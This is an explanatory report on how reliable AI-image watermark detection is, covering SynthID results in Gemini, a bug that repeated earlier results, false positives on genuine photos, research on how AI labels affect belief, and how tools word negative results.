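In January 2026 the White House posted a picture that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Homeland Security Secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, and there she looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the White House version through Gemini:

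1. Gemini reported that SynthID indicated the use of Google's AI, both in the posted file and in a copy that the reporters had cropped and re-encoded.
2. Hours later, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
3. Less than an hour after that, Gemini reported that, based on SynthID, Google AI had not made the image.

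Google told the reporters that its staff couldn't reproduce the first result. It asked for the exact files and prompt, and the reporters sent the files but hadn't kept the prompt. Google never explained the discrepancy. Without another way to read the watermark, The Intercept couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss. The second answer was wrong, since the White House didn't dispute that someone had doctored the picture.

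Lead Stories later found a bug in Gemini. Schenk opened four Gemini chats and uploaded an AI-generated file and a genuine one to each, in varying order. Every time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second. In a further test, a genuine image uploaded first caused Gemini to report no watermark in a marked video. Several colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

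This is strong evidence, because Schenk knew where each file came from and Google acknowledged the fault. The bug doesn't explain why Gemini's answers to The Intercept changed, since it would have made Gemini repeat its first answer within a chat. Because of the bug, anyone who checked several files in one chat before mid-July should check them again.

Chatbots also judge pictures without running a detector. Full Fact asked several chatbots neutrally worded questions about viral claims, and two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all claimed that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. A user who asks "Is this real?" may not notice whether the chatbot's reply is based on a watermark check or only on its own assessment of the image.

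### Genuine photographs flagged as AI

Google acknowledges in its FAQ for the SynthID website that the detector can, in very rare cases, flag content that was never watermarked. Several such cases have been reported publicly, some with stronger evidence than others.

In *Novel Vulnerability Report* (February 2026), the photographer Georg Berg reported that Gemini had attributed most or all of one of his photos to Google AI. He had taken it with a Canon camera and adjusted selected areas in Adobe Lightroom without generative tools. The file had a valid manifest from Adobe that recorded his edits. Berg proposed that Google compare SynthID results with such manifests, but Google's bug programme rejected the report.

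The evidence for this case is weak because it concerns one photo, rests on Berg's own account and comes from a Gemini chat that took place months before Google fixed the bug that mixed up results. Berg suggests that sharp textures and the edges of the edited areas caused the detector's wrong result, but he got this theory partly from Gemini, which isn't a reliable source on how the detector works. Running the original and the edited file through the SynthID website would be a much better test.

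The evidence is stronger for the five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated, described earlier, because an outside organisation documented them and Google updated its detector afterwards. But the claim that nobody used AI came from the people who had posted the images. Some AI editing tools in Google Photos add SynthID, so a detector can correctly flag a genuine photo that was retouched with one of them.

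A handful of cases can occur even with a very low error rate. Google says people make a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. If 900,000 of them concerned unmarked files and the false positive rate were 0.1%, 900 requests a day would wrongly report a mark. The FAQ doesn't give the rate.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Most people never run a detector. They see labels on some posts but not others, and may conclude that the unlabelled ones are genuine. Fact-checking labels produce a similar response. When some false headlines carry warnings, people find the headlines without warnings more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted after participants read how the labelling worked.

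Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half the pictures were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of each kind came with a true claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw a label on every AI picture. For another group, one in three pictures was mislabeled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones did.

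With labels present, participants were better at rejecting false claims shown with AI pictures, but they were also less likely to believe true claims shown with them. They were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures, most of which had no label. The researchers conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true, although it only described the picture's origin.

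These effects were small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. A combined measure of how well they told true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The posts were simulated, and half the claims were false, which is probably far more than in most people's feeds.

Other evidence is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect when they put AI labels on news headlines, perhaps because people respond differently to text and pictures. In another experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. This reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, so readers seem to judge a label partly by what surrounds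 it.

Readers' suspicion of labels may limit the effect. In the group where every label was correct, 67% of participants still thought they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures.

Together, the studies make it plausible that incomplete labelling gives unlabelled pictures some unearned credibility, but they don't suggest a large effect. They tested labels in a feed, and none measured how people respond when they upload a suspicious picture to a detector and read "not detected". People may trust that result more than a missing label because they asked a direct question.

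The opposite mistake could become more common as marking spreads. Young and colleagues warn that people may discredit authentic media because it has no provenance record. A genuine photo sent through a messaging app will often have none.

### Wording the result

Google describes the same negative result differently in two places. On its Gemini help page, it says that if SynthID isn't detected, the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". That is too strong, because Google says further down the page that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. In the FAQ for the SynthID website, Google more carefully describes "Watermark not detected" as the absence of a confident signal and says this does not entirely rule out AI.

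| Tool | What its maker says about a negative result | Includes lost marks in that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google AI didn't make or edit the file; another company's AI may have | No |
| SynthID website | No confident signal; AI not entirely ruled out | Yes |
| OpenAI's tool | No OpenAI signals found; an OpenAI tool may still have made the file | Yes |

TikTok takes a similar approach to OpenAI. The EBU reports that TikTok warns of "weak signals" in files whose metadata has been removed, whose watermark has degraded, or that were made before TikTok began marking content.

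Gemini can also report that the origin isn't clear. Google says the common reasons are that a picture has too little detail to watermark or that an AI edit was too small. Both reasons concern how the content was made, so a picture that later lost its watermark in a messaging app could still get a plain negative result.

An "inconclusive" result is useful only if the detector reserves it for borderline scores, as a detector that can abstain would. As an illustration, suppose a detector finds the mark in 60% of marked images, returns "inconclusive" for 30% and misses the mark in 10%. It also returns "inconclusive" for 5% of unmarked images and has no false positives. The table shows the probability that an image is AI-generated after each result, again starting from even odds.

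| Answer | Every AI image has the mark | 30% of AI images have it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 86% | 71% |
| Not detected | 10% | 42% |
| Either one, reported as "not detected" | 29% | 45% |

The "inconclusive" category separates damaged marks from clean negatives. If every AI image has the mark, an inconclusive result is a good reason to look for a better copy. But when most AI images never had the mark, an image with a "not detected" result still has a 42% chance of being AI-generated. If a tool called every negative result inconclusive, users could not tell from the label whether a mark was damaged or the result was a clean negative.

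A clearer message would state what the tool checked for and what it can't rule out, such as "We found no SynthID watermark. AI may still have made this image, using a tool without SynthID, or the watermark may have been lost." The tool could also measure a file's size and compression, and warn when the copy is too poor for a reliable check.

Measure 2.3 of the Code of Practice requires clear results that identify the technique behind them, but it leaves companies to decide whether to explain what a negative result means. The Code treats a detector as effective when people can understand its results, but it sets no numerical standard for this and makes user studies optional. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would follow one file from its creation to a dispute, remove its provenance record or introduce conflicting evidence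 along the way, and assess whether people reach a decision that the evidence supports.
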